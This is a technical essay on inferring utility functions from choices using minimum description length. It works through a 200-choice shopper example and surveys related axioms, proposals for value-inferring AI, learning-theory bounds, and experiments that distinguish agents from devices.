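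Afriat's utility function grows with the data, as the table does, because every purchase adds a plane (an expression with two new numbers). The function can also leave ties. In the earlier example of two purchases, it gives (8,0), (6,1) and (4,2) the same utility at prices (1,2), so the analyst needs more bits to specify which one the buyer took. Unlike the table, Afriat's function restricts choices on some new budgets. Curve fitting also has the problem of formulas that grow with the data. Some polynomial of degree n − 1 passes exactly through any n points with distinct horizontal positions, but according to the tutorial, it typically fits new points from the same source very badly.

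### Two hundred choices

Suppose a shopper chooses 200 times between two bundles, each with *a* units of one good and *b* units of another. The reference language has eight symbols: *a*, *b*, 1, 2, +, ×, min and neg (the minus sign). Since 2³ = 8, each symbol takes 3 bits.

Formulas are written in prefix notation, which puts each operation before its inputs, so a + 2b becomes + a × 2 b. This notation needs no brackets or end marker, because a reader can tell when every operation has all its inputs. The formulas therefore form a prefix code, and the prior probability of + a × 2 b is 2^−15, or one in 32,768.

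One more bit specifies whether the rule is to maximise or minimise utility. The number of choices a candidate gets wrong, k, can be anything from 0 to 200, so stating it takes log₂ 201, or 7.65 bits. Identifying those choices takes log₂ C(200,k) bits, where C(200,k) is the number of ways to select k items from 200. When a candidate gives both bundles the same utility, one extra bit records the choice. In this example only the constant function produces such ties.

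| Utility function and rule | L(U) | L(rule) | Mistakes | L(choices given U, rule) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, maximised | 3 | 1 | none, but 200 ties | 207.7 | 211.7 |
| a + 2b, maximised | 15 | 1 | 10 | 62.0 | 78.0 |
| a + 2b + min(a,b), maximised | 27 | 1 | 7 | 48.7 | 76.7 |
| −(a + 2b), minimised | 18 | 1 | 10 | 62.0 | 81.0 |

The constant has the shortest formula and the worst score. Its description takes about 212 bits, longer than the 200 bits of a plain copy of the record, because the formula, the rule and the count of mistakes add bits without saving any on the choices. The formula a + 2b takes 12 more bits to write than the constant but saves about 146 on the choices. Its total is 122 bits shorter than the plain copy. At most one record in 2^122 can have so short a description in this code, so we can safely rule out that the shopper was flipping coins.

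If she had chosen by flipping a coin, a + 2b would have got about half of her choices wrong and scored around 219 bits, which is worse than the constant. The formula doesn't need to be very accurate to be useful, though. It could make at most 63 mistakes and still be shorter than the plain copy.

The comparison between a + 2b and a + 2b + min(a,b) is much closer. The longer formula gives extra utility to balanced bundles. Offered (7,0) or (2,2), a shopper who maximises a + 2b takes (7,0), with a utility of 7 against 6, but the additional term raises the utility of (2,2) to 8. That term adds four symbols, which take 12 bits, but it removes three mistakes, which saves 13.3 bits. The shorter formula is 4,096 times as probable under the prior, but the observed choices are about 9,800 times as probable under the longer one, so the longer formula is 2.4 times as probable after both are taken into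 account.

I wouldn't put much weight on odds like that if a single choice can reverse them, and here it can.

 With eight mistakes instead of seven, the longer formula would score 81.3 bits and lose.

The result also depends on the language. Suppose it has no symbol for min, and spelling the operation out takes four more symbols. The longer formula then needs 12 more bits and scores 88.7, while a + 2b stays at 78.0 and is favoured by odds of about 1,700 to 1, even though the shopper's behaviour is the same. Whether min should be a basic operation depends on which kinds of preference the analyst finds natural, and the invariance theorem does not help with a difference this small.

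Neither formula explains all the choices, and trying to explain them all would probably be a mistake. Listing the ten exceptions to a + 2b takes 54.3 bits, or 5.4 bits each, which is less than two symbols take. Correcting each exception separately in the formula would therefore take more bits than listing them. An extra term is worth including only if it accounts for several exceptions at once, as min(a,b) does.

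In the last row of the table, the shopper minimises the negative of a + 2b. This candidate predicts the same choices as maximising a + 2b, including the same ten mistakes. Its description is 3 bits longer because it includes the symbol neg, and no further choices could change that difference.

### Why add the two lengths?

The score gives one bit of simplicity the same weight as one bit of fit. Bayes' rule justifies this weighting if the analyst accepts code lengths as a prior. Gilboa and Schmeidler (2010), in *Simplicity and likelihood*, justify it without assuming codes or probabilities. They imagine a reasoner who can rank theories by plausibility given any database, where a database is a count of how often each type of observation has occurred. They then ask what form these rankings must take if the rankings are consistent with one another.

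Their first axiom is that the ranking is complete and transitive for every database. The second, recombination, is that if a set of observations splits into two parts that each favour theory A, it must not also split into two other parts that each favour theory B. The third, the Archimedean axiom, is that if some batch of observations favours A, enough copies of that batch must make A more plausible than B, however simple B is.

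They add two conditions to make the mathematics work. For any four theories, further observations must be able to put them in any order, and for any three, further observations must be able to make them equally plausible. Given all five, there is a number w(A) for each theory and a number v(A,x) for each theory and type of observation, such that the reasoner ranks theories by

w(A) + the sum of v(A,x) over all the observations.

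The natural reading is that v(A,x) is the logarithm of the probability that A gives to x, and w(A) measures how simple A is. If w(A) is minus the length of the theory, the sum v(A,x) + w(A) is the description-length score with its sign reversed. Akaike's information criterion, which statisticians use to penalise extra parameters, has the same form.

The theorem supports adding simplicity to fit, but it does not determine w. An analyst who counts every bit of a formula twice would also satisfy the axioms. She would prefer a + 2b to the longer formula, because the extra term would add 24 bits to her penalty for length and improve the fit by only 13.3 bits. An analyst who prefers longer formulas would satisfy the axioms too. The axioms do not require w to measure simplicity, and Gilboa and Schmeidler note that it could reflect some other prior preference for a theory.

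The recombination axiom also restricts the kinds of theory an analyst can compare. Gilboa and Schmeidler give the example of a common disease that causes either of two symptoms but rarely both, and a rare disease that typically causes both. Two observations of the first symptom suggest the common disease, and so do two of the second, but one of each suggests the rare disease. The axiom fails because the observations together carry information that they do not carry separately. A shopper who likes variety would cause the same problem, because her choice today depends on what she had yesterday. The axioms suit theories in which the agent has a stable utility function and makes independent mistakes.

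Even the score in the 200-choice example isn't quite additive, because the number of bits a mistake adds depends on how many others there are. Going from no mistakes to one adds 7.6 bits, while going from nine to ten adds 4.3. To make the score additive, the analyst can assume a fixed error rate in advance. At 5 per cent, each mistake takes 4.2 bits more than a correct prediction, so avoiding three of them saves slightly more than the 12 bits for min(a,b). At 10 per cent, each mistake takes only 3.2 bits more, and a + 2b scores better. The two functions score equally at an error rate of one in 17. An analyst who expects people to make more mistakes should therefore be slower to complicate the utility function to explain their odd choices.

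Gilboa and Schmeidler have a more general doubt about measuring simplicity in bits. The theory y = 1.30972x takes many more bits than y = 2x, but most people would consider them about equally simple. If the bits needed for 1.30972 were used for steps of computation instead, the theory could become far more complicated than a straight line. The problem is severe in the eight-symbol language because it has no decimals. To give b a weight of 1.30972, the analyst would have to multiply both weights by 100,000 and write 100,000a + 130,972b, which takes dozens of symbols.

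A utility function's parameters should be stated only as precisely as the data justify. Under Rissanen's criterion, a parameter estimated from 200 choices takes ½ log₂ 200, or about 3.8 bits, which is enough to distinguish roughly 14 values, so a sample of that size doesn't justify five decimal places. But this still counts a bit used to encode a parameter the same as a bit used to encode an additional operation, and Gilboa and Schmeidler leave open what a better measure would be.

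Their argument also applies to economists who avoid the issue by assuming a functional form. Maximum likelihood needs some restriction on the candidates, because if the analyst considers every conceivable theory, one of them will give the data a probability of 1. If she considers only Cobb-Douglas functions, likelihood ranks them objectively, but her decision to consider only those functions was subjective.

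### Freeman's proposal

The shopper's analyst had a list of options and knew what the shopper could choose. People interested in artificial intelligence and ethics made some early proposals for inferring utility functions from less information. One was a design for an AI that would use the behaviour of the people around it to work out what they want, and then act on it. Freeman (2007) defended the design in *UCaRtMaAI paper* on SL4, a mailing list about advanced technology.

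Freeman's AI considers many possible explanations of everyone's behaviour at once. Each explanation includes people's beliefs as well as their goals. The speed prior, which favours programs that are both short and fast, assigns each explanation a prior probability. The simplest explanations that fit the AI's observations tend to be the most probable.

The computer engineer Wei Dai raised two objections. One was that if somebody asks the AI to get an apple, what she hopes to achieve depends on what she expects the AI to do, which depends on what she thinks it believes about her expectations, and so on in a circle. Freeman replied that each explanation contains a guess about the person's beliefs, including what she thinks the AI will do, and the algorithm goes no further. Any more reflection has to take place inside that guess, and the preference for simple explanations keeps it bounded. This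 makes the calculation well defined, but Freeman admitted that he could not work out what the AI would do about the apple.

Dai's other objection was that adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves behaviour unchanged, so how to add up different people's utilities can't be determined from behaviour. Freeman proposed making every utility a whole number in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1,023. Many rescaled versions would then fall outside the range, and the AI could average the rest. He also argued that some algorithm for comparing different people's utilities must exist, because people make such comparisons all the time. Most would agree, for example, that one person's wish to stay alive tomorrow outweighs another's wish to eat dinner.

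The fixed range excludes some rescalings, but a function with values from 0 to 10 still fits within it when multiplied by 100. Preferring the shorter expression would break the tie, since + a × 2 b is two symbols shorter than × 2 + a × 2 b, but this difference in notation doesn't measure how much the shopper cares. People's ability to compare utilities also doesn't show that they use Freeman's method.

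Another correspondent, Joshua Fox, suggested that the AI discount future utility. Freeman (2007) replied in *Compassion vs Respect; Exponential discounting of utility* that an AI with a discount rate of 10 per cent, in an economy growing at 20 per cent, might postpone every benefit indefinitely. He thought it might be reasonable for the AI to guess how to discount at the same time as it guesses utilities. In a description-length score, the discount rate would then be part of the explanation, and it would have to shorten the rest by more bits than it takes to describe. Freeman also didn't know how to bound the computational search without a finite time horizon.

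The blogger Peter (2007), in *AI Motivated by Compassion and Respect*, thought the proposal came close to what people would need if they had unlimited computing power. But he found no clear explanation of how the AI would infer utility functions from behaviour, though he had not read the source code. He also complained that Freeman adjusted parameters to make particular cases match intuition, when a general method might do better in unforeseen conditions. One of those parameters was the weight on harming people relative to helping them, which Freeman guessed might be about ten. This weight governs how the AI uses the utilities it has inferred, so a better method of inferring them would not determine it.

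### Oesterheld's proposal

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts from a world in which nobody has marked out the agents, let alone their options. His model is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells that change state in discrete steps according to a fixed rule. A structure is any pattern on a finite set of cells, and a utility function assigns a number to each possible history of the whole world. To find out what a structure s wants, he uses Bayes' rule:

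P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s).

He suggests using Solomonoff's prior for P(u), which makes a utility function less probable the more symbols it takes to describe. P(s | u) is the probability that an approximately rational agent who wanted to maximise u would have chosen the structure s. He introduces this imaginary agent because a physical world contains only the structure, with no hidden utility function that could make the hypothesis true. Taking logarithms turns the formula into the familiar sum of two code lengths. The sum has no separate term for the choice rule, because the assumption of approximate rationality replaces it.

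The likelihood P(s | u) is higher if the structure s increases u, but lower if many other structures would too. Entropy rises almost everywhere, whatever structures are present, so very many structures would suit an agent that wanted to increase it. The probabilities of all structures must sum to one, so each of these gets only a small share, and rising entropy is therefore weak evidence that entropy is a structure's utility function. A utility function tailored to one structure may give that structure a high likelihood, but its description is long, so its prior is low.

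On this account, rocks and other structures without goals should mostly get constant utility functions, which are indifferent between all histories. In the 200-choice example, a shopper who flips coins would also get a constant function, because it would score better than a + 2b. Oesterheld relies on this result to apply the formula to every structure without first separating agents from everything else.

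Oesterheld also defines a structure's welfare as the average of all utility functions, weighted by their posterior probabilities, rather than choosing a single function. If a + 2b and a + 2b + min(a,b) were the only candidates for the shopper, the first would get a weight of about 29 per cent and the second 71 per cent, which seems a fairer summary of a 1.3-bit difference than choosing only the second. But averaging requires the functions to share a scale, so Dai's objection applies here too. Oesterheld acknowledges that u and 2u represent the same preferences but affect the total differently, and he sets the problem aside.

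The likelihood is not fully specified either, because it depends on what a rational agent would choose, and decision theorists disagree about that. The sums also run over all structures, time steps and possible utility functions, and Solomonoff's prior is incomputable. Oesterheld points out that this makes the proposal hard to criticise as well as hard to use. Trivial structures with trivial preferences might dominate the total, but nobody can run the calculation to find out.

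## Searching for the shortest description, and testing its predictions

To get an answer, an analyst has to replace the Kolmogorov complexity in Oesterheld's sums with something computable, and every available substitute loses something. Whether the descriptions selected this way also predict an agent's next choices is a separate question. Mathematicians have answered part of it, and experiments provide evidence about the rest.

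### Substitutes for Kolmogorov complexity

The simplest substitute is a restricted grammar, a small language in which every expression is a formula that a computer can evaluate. The analyst lists the formulas in order of length and scores each one. In the eight-symbol grammar of the 200-choice example, there are 1,652 formulas of up to five symbols and about 2.6 million of up to nine. The search is finite, because a formula longer than the best total score so far cannot improve on that score. Finishing it in that example, though, would require going up to 22 symbols, or more than 10^17 formulas. Analysts therefore explore only part of the list, often by symbolic regression, a family of methods that search for a formula to fit the data. They report the shortest description they found, but a shorter one may exist.

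Richer languages also limit what an analyst can learn and confirm. The computer scientist Gold studied a learner who goes through a list of rules and always guesses the first one that fits the data so far. As Li and Vitanyi explain, if the true rule is on the list, the learner eventually settles on a correct rule but can never tell that this has happened. No method can learn every rule that a computer could follow, because an agent could run the analyst's method, see what the analyst is about to predict, and do something else.

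Rissanen's formula, which adds ½ log₂ n bits for each fitted parameter, is easy to calculate. He derived it by keeping only the largest terms of an approximation, so it is most reliable for long records. It also adds the same number of bits for every parameter, however much that parameter can encode. The utility function sin(θa) has a single parameter, but unless the quantities of *a* stand in simple ratios to one another, some value of θ will produce almost any ranking of them. Such a function can encode a record in the digits of θ, while the formula counts only ½ log₂ n bits for θ.

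Normalised maximum likelihood measures the flexibility of a class of models directly. Suppose someone drinks tea or coffee on two mornings, and the only parameter is the probability of tea. If the analyst fits the parameter separately to each possible record, two teas get a probability of 1, two coffees also get 1, and each of the two mixed records gets ¼. These add up to 2.5, which is too much for one probability distribution. Dividing them all by 2.5 solves the problem and makes every record's code log₂ 2.5, or 1.3 bits, longer than its best fit. In general, the code length is

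−log P(D | best fit to D) + log of the sum, over every possible record D′, of P(D′ | best fit to D′).

For the person who drank tea on 90 mornings out of 100, the two terms are 46.9 and 3.7 bits. The total, 50.6 bits, is almost the same as for the two-part code. Rissanen's formula would give 3.3 bits for the second term. *Minimum Description Length Principle for Maximum Entropy Model Selection* (2012) justifies preferring this code on the grounds that, if the sum is finite, its worst-case excess over the best fit is smaller than any other code's.

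*Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) states that the code length depends on the data and the class of models, but not on how the analyst writes the models down. This seems to remove the arbitrariness of notation, but an analyst who wants to prefer one utility function to another within the class still needs a grammar. For example, an agent who chooses once from each pair of three options and once from all three can produce 24 possible records, six of which fit a strict ranking. Each ranking gives its own record a probability of 1, so these probabilities sum to 6, and any consistent record takes log₂ 6, or 2.6 bits, compared with 4.6 for a plain copy. The code is shorter when the agent is consistent, but its length is the same for all six rankings.

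Leonid Levin proposed a substitute that covers all programs and takes account of their running time:

Kt(x) = the smallest value of length(p) + log₂(number of steps p takes), over all programs p that print x.

A computer can find this value. Once one program has printed x, only a finite number of others could give a lower value, and the computer can stop each of them after a limited number of steps. The search still takes an impractically long time unless the answer is short. The measure also favours agents who compute little, because each doubling of the running time adds a bit. A rule that compares a million routes and takes the best scores about 20 bits higher than a rule that looks at one route, even if the traveller did compare them all.

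The newest substitute is to have a large language model write candidate programs, fit them to the choices, and revise the ones that predict best. The programs can express almost anything, but nobody knows how close the best one found is to the shortest. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) notes that such a search inherits biases from the language model's training data, whereas symbolic regression is driven by the choices but can express less. Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues (2025) found that their method, CogFunSearch, produced better programs when the prompt described the dataset and suggested models that learn from reward than when it was uninformative.

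### Rescoring in a second grammar

The list of symbols used in a description-length score can build in the assumption of a Cobb-Douglas function, which is easier to miss there than when an economist assumes it explicitly.

Both ab and min(a + 2b, 2a + b) rationalise the earlier buyer's two purchases. In the eight-symbol grammar, ab takes three symbols and the other function takes eleven, so ab is favoured by 24 bits, or prior odds of about 17 million to 1. Suppose a second analyst, who thinks in terms of Afriat's construction, uses a grammar in which every utility function is the minimum of a list of planes. Each plane has two weights from 0 to 3, at two bits each, and one more bit indicates whether another plane follows. In this grammar min(a + 2b, 2a + b) takes 10 bits. The grammar cannot express ab exactly, because ab has smooth indifference curves, and closer approximations need more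 planes. Although both analysts have seen the same purchases and both prefer the shortest description, at prices (1,4) and income 8 the first predicts that the buyer will choose (4,1) and the second predicts (8,0).

To test for this problem, the analyst can score the leading candidates again in a second grammar, preferably one written by someone who hasn't seen the result. This takes little work, because only L(U) and L(rule) change, while each candidate's mistakes and the bits needed to list them stay the same. The analyst should also repeat the search, since the new grammar may have a short formula for something the old one could barely express. If the winner changes, the most useful next step is to observe a choice for which the two winners make different predictions, such as the one at prices (1,4).

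The disagreement goes away with enough data. Suppose one function mispredicts 5 per cent of choices between two options and another mispredicts 8 per cent. Encoding the mistakes takes about 0.29 bits per choice for the first and 0.40 for the second. The more accurate function would therefore make up a 24-bit disadvantage after roughly 210 choices, but a person's recorded choices may well be fewer than that.

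### Why a short description might predict

Solomonoff's theorem covers a mixture of all programs. A simpler argument from learning theory applies to a single function that an analyst has chosen.

Suppose the observed choices and the future ones are independent draws from the same circumstances. A function that would mispredict more than a fraction ε of them has a chance of at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below e^(−εm), of getting m choices in a row right. For a function of L bits, choose ε so that e^(−εm) equals δ × 2^−L. By Kraft's inequality, these chances add up to at most δ over all the functions in the code. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function that fits all m choices has an error rate of at most

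(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

With 500 choices and δ = 5 per cent, the limit on the error rate is 2.7 per cent for a function of 15 bits and 8.9 per cent for one of 60 bits. For a table that copies 500 yes-or-no choices, the limit is 70 per cent, which is worthless because guessing would be wrong only half the time.

The guarantee holds for short descriptions because there are so few of them that it is unlikely any would fit the choices by luck. The functions they describe need not be simple in any ordinary sense. A grammar could describe a bizarre function in three bits, and the guarantee would still hold for it, as long as the analyst fixed the grammar before seeing the choices. This makes the argument more robust than the claim that people have simple tastes, but also weaker. It limits the error of short functions without implying that long ones predict badly, and it doesn't cover choices in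 new circumstances.

### How many purchases it takes to predict demand

Without some restriction on the utility function, even unlimited data on purchases may not help predict new ones. Consider a shopper with an income of 2 who faces prices of (1,1) one day, (½,2) the next, (¼,4) the day after, and so on. Each day she could spend any share between one third and two thirds of her income on the first good. Whichever shares she chooses, the bundle she buys on one day would cost more than 2 at any other day's prices. Her purchases therefore never reveal a preference between two of her bundles, so GARP holds, and an increasing, concave utility function rationalises all of them. After observing a thousand of these days, an analyst still can't tell where in the range her share will fall on a new day.

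Beigman and Vohra proved that if the analyst assumes only that more is better, no method can guarantee useful predictions from any finite number of purchases under every possible distribution of prices and budgets. *Efficiently Learning from Revealed Preference* (Zadimoghaddam and Roth, 2012) starts from this result. According to Balcan, Daniely and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Economic Parameters from Revealed Preferences*, also assuming concavity does not help. This is a worst-case result, and prediction may be much easier under a particular distribution. Beigman and Vohra also found that a finite number of purchases is enough if the utility functions satisfy a condition that limits jumps.

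Zadimoghaddam and Roth showed how to learn linear utility functions, in which each good has a fixed value per unit and only a limited amount is available. If a buyer takes more bread than cheese, the ratio of bread's value to cheese's must be at least the ratio of their prices. Each purchase can therefore narrow the possible range of this ratio for some pair of goods, and the analyst predicts with any values that fit all the ranges. The number of purchases needed grows roughly with the square of the number of goods. Balcan and colleagues reduced this to d/ε for d goods and an error rate of ε, up to logarithmic factors, and showed that little further improvement is possible. For ten goods and a 5 per cent error rate, ignoring unstated constants, the earlier formula gives about 15,000 purchases and the later one 200.

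They found similar figures for CES functions when the analyst already knows the exponent ρ. When the buyer uses goods in fixed proportions, such as left and right shoes, the number of purchases needed doesn't grow with the number of goods, because a single bundle reveals the proportions.

Their learner is close to a description-length method in that about d of the observed purchases are enough to specify the function it produces, so the description stops growing while the record grows. Afriat's construction lacks this property, and Zadimoghaddam and Roth point out that it therefore tends to overfit. But neither paper counts bits, and their main guarantees assume a buyer who maximises a function in the chosen class. The analyst still has to choose the class, as PEARL users do when they decide between a formula and a neural network.

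### Counting preferences

A record of choices that fits no single utility function may come from one agent who makes mistakes, one agent whose preferences vary with the situation, or several people with different preferences. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler proposed finding the smallest number of preference orderings that explains every choice. This number can be far too high when people make mistakes, because each mistake may need an ordering of its own.

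Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, instead minimises

k + λε_k,

where k is the number of preferences and ε_k is the smallest number of choices that k preferences leave unexplained. An extra preference is worth including only if it explains at least 1/λ more choices. With a small enough λ, the method returns Houtman and Maks's answer of one preference and a list of exceptions. With λ above 1, it returns the answer of Kalai and co-authors.

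Liang proves that the method finds the true number, K, with a probability that approaches 1 as the number of choices, n, grows. The choice problems must be repeated draws from a fixed distribution. The analyst must know an upper limit p̄ on the probability of a mistake and set λ = 1/(p̄n), so that a preference has to explain more choices than mistakes alone would account for. The preferences must also differ enough to leave evidence. For two preferences, this evidence consists of pairs of choices in which the agent picked different options although both were available each time. For K preferences, it consists of sets of K choices, each of a different option, with all K options available every time. The number of such sets that don't overlap, as a fraction of all choices, must exceed

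p̄ / (1 − p̄)^K.

With two preferences and mistakes in up to 5 per cent of choices, that means at least six pairs per hundred choices. The condition can't be met if there are many preferences or frequent mistakes, for instance with six preferences and a p̄ of 10 per cent.

Liang applies the method to Crawford and Pendakur's data on the milk purchases of 500 Danish households, with one observation per household. She treats their approximate counts as exact.

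| Preferences | Unexplained households | Newly explained | Worth including if p̄ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | – | – |
| 2 | 79 | 100 | 20% |
| 3 | 26 | 53 | 10.6% |
| 4 | 8 | 18 | 3.6% |
| 5 | 0 | 8 | 1.6% |

Five preferences explain every purchase, but the fifth accounts for only eight households. If households make mistakes even 2 per cent of the time, Liang's method treats those eight purchases as errors. Most of the uncertainty is about p̄, since plausible values give two to four preferences.

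The formula resembles a two-part code, except that it counts preferences instead of bits. A full ranking of the 500 observed bundles takes about 3,770 bits to write out, while listing an exception takes at most 18. A second ranking that explains 100 more households would save at most 1,800 bits, so including it would lengthen the code unless it had a much shorter description, such as a formula. A code would also have to specify which preference governs each choice, and Liang's penalty omits this.

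Finding the right number of preference rankings doesn't reveal what they are. Liang shows that no record of choices, even one without mistakes, can uniquely identify a set of three or more rankings. She also finds that penalising only the number of rankings favours sets that permit as many different choices as possible. To recover which choices the true rankings permit, she instead penalises the number of distinct choices a set of rankings could explain.

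### Evidence from human and animal choices

Researchers have tested machine-made theories most often on gambles and on tasks in which people or animals learn from rewards. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) gives a typical example of a gambling task, a choice between $27 for sure and a gamble that pays $25 with a probability of 90 per cent and $92 otherwise. In 2021 Peterson and co-authors combined large experiments with neural networks that take the payoffs and probabilities as inputs and predict what people choose. A flexible network of this kind shows how much of the behaviour is predictable, which provides a benchmark for shorter theories.

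Fudenberg and co-authors turned this comparison into a measure called completeness. If guessing has an error of 0.50, a theory 0.30 and the best available predictor 0.25, the theory is 80 per cent complete, because it reduces the error by 0.20 out of a possible 0.25. They pair completeness with restrictiveness, which measures how badly the theory fits artificial data. A complete theory has captured something about people if it is also restrictive, but not if it would fit any data. Restrictiveness does a similar job to the second term of normalised maximum likelihood, since both depend on how well a class fits hypothetical records rather than on the length of a formula.

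*Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) used symbolic regression on an investment task and found formulas that predicted people's allocations better than hand-made models did. The formulas suggest that people respond to salient features of the problem rather than evaluate the whole distribution of outcomes. If so, a grammar whose symbols refer only to payoffs and probabilities would have excluded the best descriptions.

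The most detailed evidence on length comes from Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*. They used five datasets in which humans, rats, flies or monkeys chose repeatedly between options whose rewards changed over time. A language model rewrote programs over many generations, at first only to improve their fit and then to simplify them while keeping the fit at or above a set minimum. Half the subjects in each dataset were excluded from the search and used for testing.

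On these subjects, the best-fitting programs beat the leading hand-made model in every dataset. The average probability they gave to the subject's actual choice was 5.8 percentage points higher for humans and between about 0.5 and 1.4 points higher in the other datasets. They also predicted about as well as neural networks, unlike the programs in Castro Rivadeneira and colleagues' earlier work. But they were nearly 13 times as complex as the hand-made models. Simplification reduced them to between 30 and 10 per cent of that complexity, depending on the floor. The simplest had about 59 per cent of the complexity of the hand-made models, and 54 of the 58 evolved programs still predicted significantly better than those models.

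A simpler theory often predicted better than a more complex one that a person had written. Among the discovered programs, however, prediction got steadily worse as they became simpler. This is consistent with minimum description length, which permits longer programs when there is more data. If a longer program raises the average probability assigned to 100,000 observed choices from 60 to 60.5 per cent, it saves about 1,200 bits, enough for some 150 extra characters of code at eight bits each. A gain of 5.8 percentage points would allow about 1,660. It is unclear whether the best-fitting programs would save enough bits to justify their length, because Kasenberg and colleagues measure complexity by Halstead effort, which uses the number of variables and operations to estimate how hard a program is for a programmer to understand. Halstead effort isn't measured in bits, so adding it to the fit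 requires choosing a conversion rate.

Simplifying the programs also led to a new prediction. In the human task, the discovered programs seemed to adjust the value of the chosen option gradually, as standard theories assume. The researchers found they could replace this gradual adjustment with a rule that overwrites the old value with the latest reward, while the values of the other options drift towards the recent average. If people follow that rule, a high reward on the last trial should make them repeat their choice, but high rewards on earlier trials should make them switch. The standard theory predicts that earlier rewards also encourage repetition. A new analysis of the data found the pattern predicted by the new rule.

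Other recent work measures simplicity in other ways. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, report that networks of one to four units often outperform classical models of learning. They measure size by counting units, but each unit has several weights, and each weight can take many bits. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* describes how a language model's explanation of people's choices between products led, after refinement, to an interpretable model that predicted as well as a large network. Its comparisons use Akaike's criterion, which counts a model's parameters but ignores the length of the formula that contains them.

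*Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to writing down utility functions. The researchers asked people to invent games for a simulated room full of toys and translated 98 of them by hand into programs that award points for what a player does. Five structures made up 47.5 per cent of everything in these programs, so a code with short names for them would shorten most of the games. But half of the 126 structures appeared only once, and a grammar fixed in advance would probably lack some of them. The participants stated their goals, so the study did not infer them from choices. It scored programs on 89 features rather than on length, with weights learned by comparing real games with corrupted ones. Ratings from a hundred people showed no significant difference between the real games and generated ones of similar types, but the raters judged generated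 games of unfamiliar types harder to understand and less fun to play.

*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) follows the description-length idea more closely than the other recent prediction experiments. It aims for the smallest program that reproduces an agent's actions, citing Solomonoff as the reason. A language model reads a short record of behaviour and writes many Python programs that might explain it, with instructions to keep them concise and fast. Bayes' rule then weights the programs by prior probability and fit. The action a program predicts gets a probability of 1 − ε, and the other actions share ε equally, so each action the program fails to predict adds the same number of bits, as in a list of mistakes. The forecast is a weighted average of the best programs' predictions.

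Jha and colleagues tested the method on simulated agents that moved blocks around a grid, on a simulated household robot, and on people playing the grid game. It was up to 50 per cent more accurate than the alternatives, which included imitating the agent with a neural network and inferring its goals and beliefs. For human players, it predicted the next action about as well as other people did. The grid agents were the easiest case because the researchers had written them as ten small programs, whereas no such programs produced the behaviour of the robot or the human players. The method's programs need not contain a utility function, and many are routines, such as picking up each toy and putting it on a chair.

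## When a utility function is a shorter description than a plain rule

Plain routines like those in Jha and colleagues' programs are alternatives to any utility function an analyst might propose. If a routine takes fewer bits to encode than a utility function plus a rule for maximising it, the analyst has little reason to describe the behaviour in terms of what the agent wants.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a similar contrast between two ways of predicting a system. Taking the physical stance means working out what the system will do from its construction and the laws of physics. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and asking what such an agent would do. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares the stances using three of Dennett's examples.

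A falling stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws give directly. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would still leave its particular path unexplained. For a thermostat, the rule "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, includes a neural network that plays well even without looking ahead. A mechanical description of that network consists mostly of a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

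The comparison has to be about description length, because almost any policy is the best way to achieve some goal. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, prove that a policy is deterministic exactly when some combination of goal and environment makes it the only optimal policy. For any deterministic policy, one can invent an environment in which every departure from it lowers the chance of success. A policy that flips a coin between two actions can never be the only optimal one, because always taking the better action, or either one if they are equally good, does at least as well.

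Limited memory changes this result. Suppose a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has passed the first. He will fail if he always turns off or never does. Flipping a coin at each exit succeeds a quarter of the time, which is the best he can do. McGregor and colleagues use a puzzle of this kind to show that a random policy can be uniquely best among policies without memory. Their main theorem still covers the stone, and they question whether checking if a system's behaviour is optimal for some task can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

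### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turn Dennett's contrast into a calculation. At each step, a system receives an input and produces an output. A device is a function that assigns probabilities to the next output, given everything that has happened so far. Each device d has a prior weight w_d, and the probability of the observed outputs, if the system is a device, is the weighted average

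M_d = the sum, over all devices d, of w_d × P(outputs | inputs, d).

An agent has a utility function u and usually takes an action that is best for it, but takes some other action with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues average over all values of ε, and then over all the utility functions they consider:

M_g = the sum, over all utility functions u, of w_u × P(outputs | inputs, u).

They start with even odds between the two kinds of explanation, so Bayes' rule gives

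P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

In the ideal version, a device or utility function with an L-bit description has a weight of 2^−L. The negative logarithms of M_d and M_g are then code lengths, and the system is probably an agent if the code length for M_g is shorter. Averaging over ε gives nearly the same code for mistakes as in the example of the shopper's 200 choices, plus a few bits wherever several actions were equally good or equally bad.

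The experiments used simpler weights. A triangle moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the cell ahead, which gives 24 situations. If the triangle has been in a situation N times and made a certain move n times there, the probability that it makes that move next is (n + 1)/(N + 4). The first move in any situation therefore takes 2 bits to encode, while a move it has made all ten times it was there takes 0.35. An agent heads for one of the balloons, and naming the balloon takes 2 bits.

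Orseau and colleagues steered the triangle along various paths and calculated both code lengths. They used natural logarithms, so the results below are converted to bits.

| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26.0 | 54.1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26.2 | 16.3 |
| To the blue balloon, with detours | 120.5 | 103.9 |
| Following the walls | 29.0 | 65.7 |
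| Towards magenta, then to green | 93.0 | 43.7 |
| 100 random moves | 204.3 | 207.9 |

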